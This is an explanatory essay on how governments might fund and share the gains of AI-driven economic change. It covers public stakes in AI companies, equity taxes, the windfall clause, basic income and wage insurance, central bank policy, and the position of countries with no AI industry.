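Alaska's voters created a public wealth fund in 1976 that receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. Since 1982 the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend, recently between about $1,000 and $3,300. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend left total employment roughly unchanged, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is popular but not fully secure. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to help fill a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

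Alaska's fund holds more than $100,000 for each resident. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would have been worth $45 billion in the spring of 2026, or about $130 for each American. At a 4 per cent return, it would pay each of them around $5 a year. Paying 270 million adults $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $81 trillion at the same return. Even if the public owned half of the AI companies, those companies would have to be worth $162 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed companies.

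Public stakes therefore can't replace taxes soon, but they are useful insurance, because the shares should rise in value if AI transforms the economy and revenue from wage taxes falls. If AI doesn't transform the economy, taxes on wages will keep funding the state and the fund won't be needed much. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for an equity tax, which companies would pay in shares. A developer with a high valuation but no profits could pay such a tax, and the government would not have to buy the shares.

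The American government already has something like a stake in every company, because it taxes profits at 21 per cent. A 5 per cent shareholding would give it a claim on 5 per cent of what remains after tax, or about 4 per cent of pre-tax profit. Raising the tax rate by 4 points would bring in about as much from a company with no deductions, and would also apply to its competitors. An advantage of shares is that their price already reflects profits expected far in the future, which the government cannot yet tax.

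Companies could also promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a promise, the windfall clause, in 2020, when profits on that scale were remote and the promise cost a company little. In one of their illustrations, a company would give nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. With world output rounded to $100 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $300 billion would give $2 billion, and one with a yearly profit of $2 trillion would give $209 billion.

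A windfall clause costs almost nothing if AI proves less profitable than expected, but it also provides nothing in the early years, when workers are already losing wages. It depends on a company keeping its promise once that has become extremely expensive. OpenAI once limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. It abandoned the limit in its 2025 restructuring, although the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares. A windfall clause would need to be a contract that outsiders could enforce in court and that the company could not escape by moving its business to a new firm.

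### Paying people

The largest American trial of a basic income gives some idea of what people would do with the money. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low and moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, it paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

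According to the first results, published in 2024, recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent more on food, rent and transport and gave more help to others. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement faded, and the researchers found no lasting gain in physical health.

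Judging by the trial, the fear that people would stop working and the hope that a modest payment would transform their lives both seem exaggerated. But the recipients could still find jobs and knew the money would end after three years. The trial can't show how people would live if there were no work for them, or whether landlords would raise rents if everyone received the payment.

Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 60 per cent of all federal receipts in fiscal 2026. A consumption tax of about 15 per cent could fund this if it applied to everything Americans buy. Exempting housing and health care would raise the rate above 20 per cent. The net cost to households as a group would be far smaller than $3.2 trillion, since most would get much of their tax back, but Congress would still have to vote for the tax.

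Wage insurance is much cheaper because it goes only to people who have lost income. Under an American programme for older workers displaced by trade, someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one could receive half the difference, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. Wage insurance would suit a gradual transition in which displaced office workers can find other jobs. It would not help graduates who never got a first job, who may be the people AI has affected most so far.

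If a benefit starts automatically, households don't have to wait for a legislature to act in a crisis. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This works for a recession but could miss gradual job losses from AI. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points every year, it would be 4 points higher after a decade without ever triggering the payments. Lawmakers could add a second trigger, such as the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work falling 2 points below its average for the previous five years. This measure would also reflect people who had given up looking for a job.

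### What central banks would face

Governments can tax and spend, but a central bank works mostly through interest rates. In an ordinary recession, customers spend less and firms dismiss staff, so the bank cuts rates to encourage spending. If a firm dismisses its accountants because AI is cheaper, lower rates won't bring back those jobs. The cuts might create jobs elsewhere, but they would also make it cheaper for the firm to borrow for more automation.

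Building data centres pushes prices up because it raises demand for electricity, chips and builders before AI produces much in return. Later, cheap AI services could pull prices down. The Federal Reserve has to pursue both high employment and stable prices, so it could at first face job losses and inflation together. The two goals would then call for opposite policies.

It would also have to judge the technology correctly. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then its chairman, persuaded colleagues not to raise rates because he suspected that computers had increased productivity more than the statistics showed. Inflation stayed low. A chairman who made the same judgment about AI and was wrong could let inflation take hold. Reuters reported that the current chairman, Kevin Warsh, has appointed a task force on what AI may mean for the economy.

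Fast growth would probably raise interest rates too, since firms would want to borrow more and people who expected to be richer would save less. The American government owes more than $40 trillion, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it up to $400 billion a year, more than the $365 billion that corporate income tax raised in the 12 months to June 2026. A treasury in that position would press its central bank to keep rates low, regardless of inflation.

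### Own, tax or wait

Supporters of public ownership have the best argument for acting early. If $45 billion buys 5 per cent of a company today and its value rises tenfold, the same sum will then buy only 0.5 per cent. A government that waits for proof that AI is transformative will pay more for the same stake, because the share price will already reflect that proof.

Owning shares in AI companies gives the state a reason to regulate them leniently. If the public owned half of a $900 billion developer, a safety order that reduced the developer's value by 10 per cent would cost the public $45 billion. A fund with small stakes in many companies, run by managers who have no contact with the safety regulator, would reduce this conflict of interest but give the state less control.

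People who prefer taxation can point out that a tax covers every company and that legislators can change the rate each year. Adam Thierer prefers broad-based taxes, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for the first stage, though he might not welcome the size of the transfers these taxes could fund.

The case for waiting is stronger for tax rates than for the systems that collect the money. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that governments introduced the income tax and the value added tax (VAT) in response to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly. A VAT is a consumption tax that firms pay at each stage of production. Britain raised its VAT from 17.5 to 20 per cent in 2011, about six months after announcing the increase. Australia needed nearly two years to introduce a similar tax from scratch. The United States has no national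 VAT, so in a sudden transition it would face a similar two-year delay, in addition to the time Congress took to agree.

A sensible order would be to build the collection system and write the benefit triggers now, acquire a modest public stake as insurance, and wait to impose high tax rates until wages fall. Only the stake would cost much if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The triggers would help in the next recession, whatever its cause.

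### Countries with no AI company

A country can lose wages to AI while the AI developer's profits go abroad. Suppose firms there replace $10 billion of wages, taxed at 25 per cent, with $4 billion of subscriptions to an American model, and keep the remaining $6 billion as profit, taxed at 15 per cent. The government loses $2.5 billion in tax on wages and gains $0.9 billion in tax on profits. It would collect another $0.6 billion if the subscription money had stayed in the country as taxable profit. Bastani and colleagues likewise find that foreign ownership of capital can widen the deficit even when a government keeps public services at their present level.

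The Philippines could lose wages as well as tax revenue. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ well over a million people there and bring in nearly a tenth of national income, mostly from foreign customers. If those customers switch to AI, the wages disappear and no local firm earns higher profits to offset the loss. A consumption tax would also raise less, because people without wages have less to spend.

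Such countries can already charge VAT on AI services that residents buy from abroad. A special tax on foreign digital companies would raise more but could provoke retaliation. Canada dropped one in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries could also buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's oil fund can. The Philippines has no comparable fund, however, and the best time for it to buy would be before its export earnings fell.

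American policies such as a national wealth fund or consumption tax would do little for people in other countries, because the money would go to Americans. The windfall clause is unusual because it is meant to benefit people everywhere, but it relies on a company's promise. A binding alternative would be a treaty letting each country tax AI profits according to how much its residents and firms spent on AI. Governments spent years negotiating a similar rule for digital companies without bringing it into force, largely because the United States, where most of those companies are based, would have had to share the revenue.
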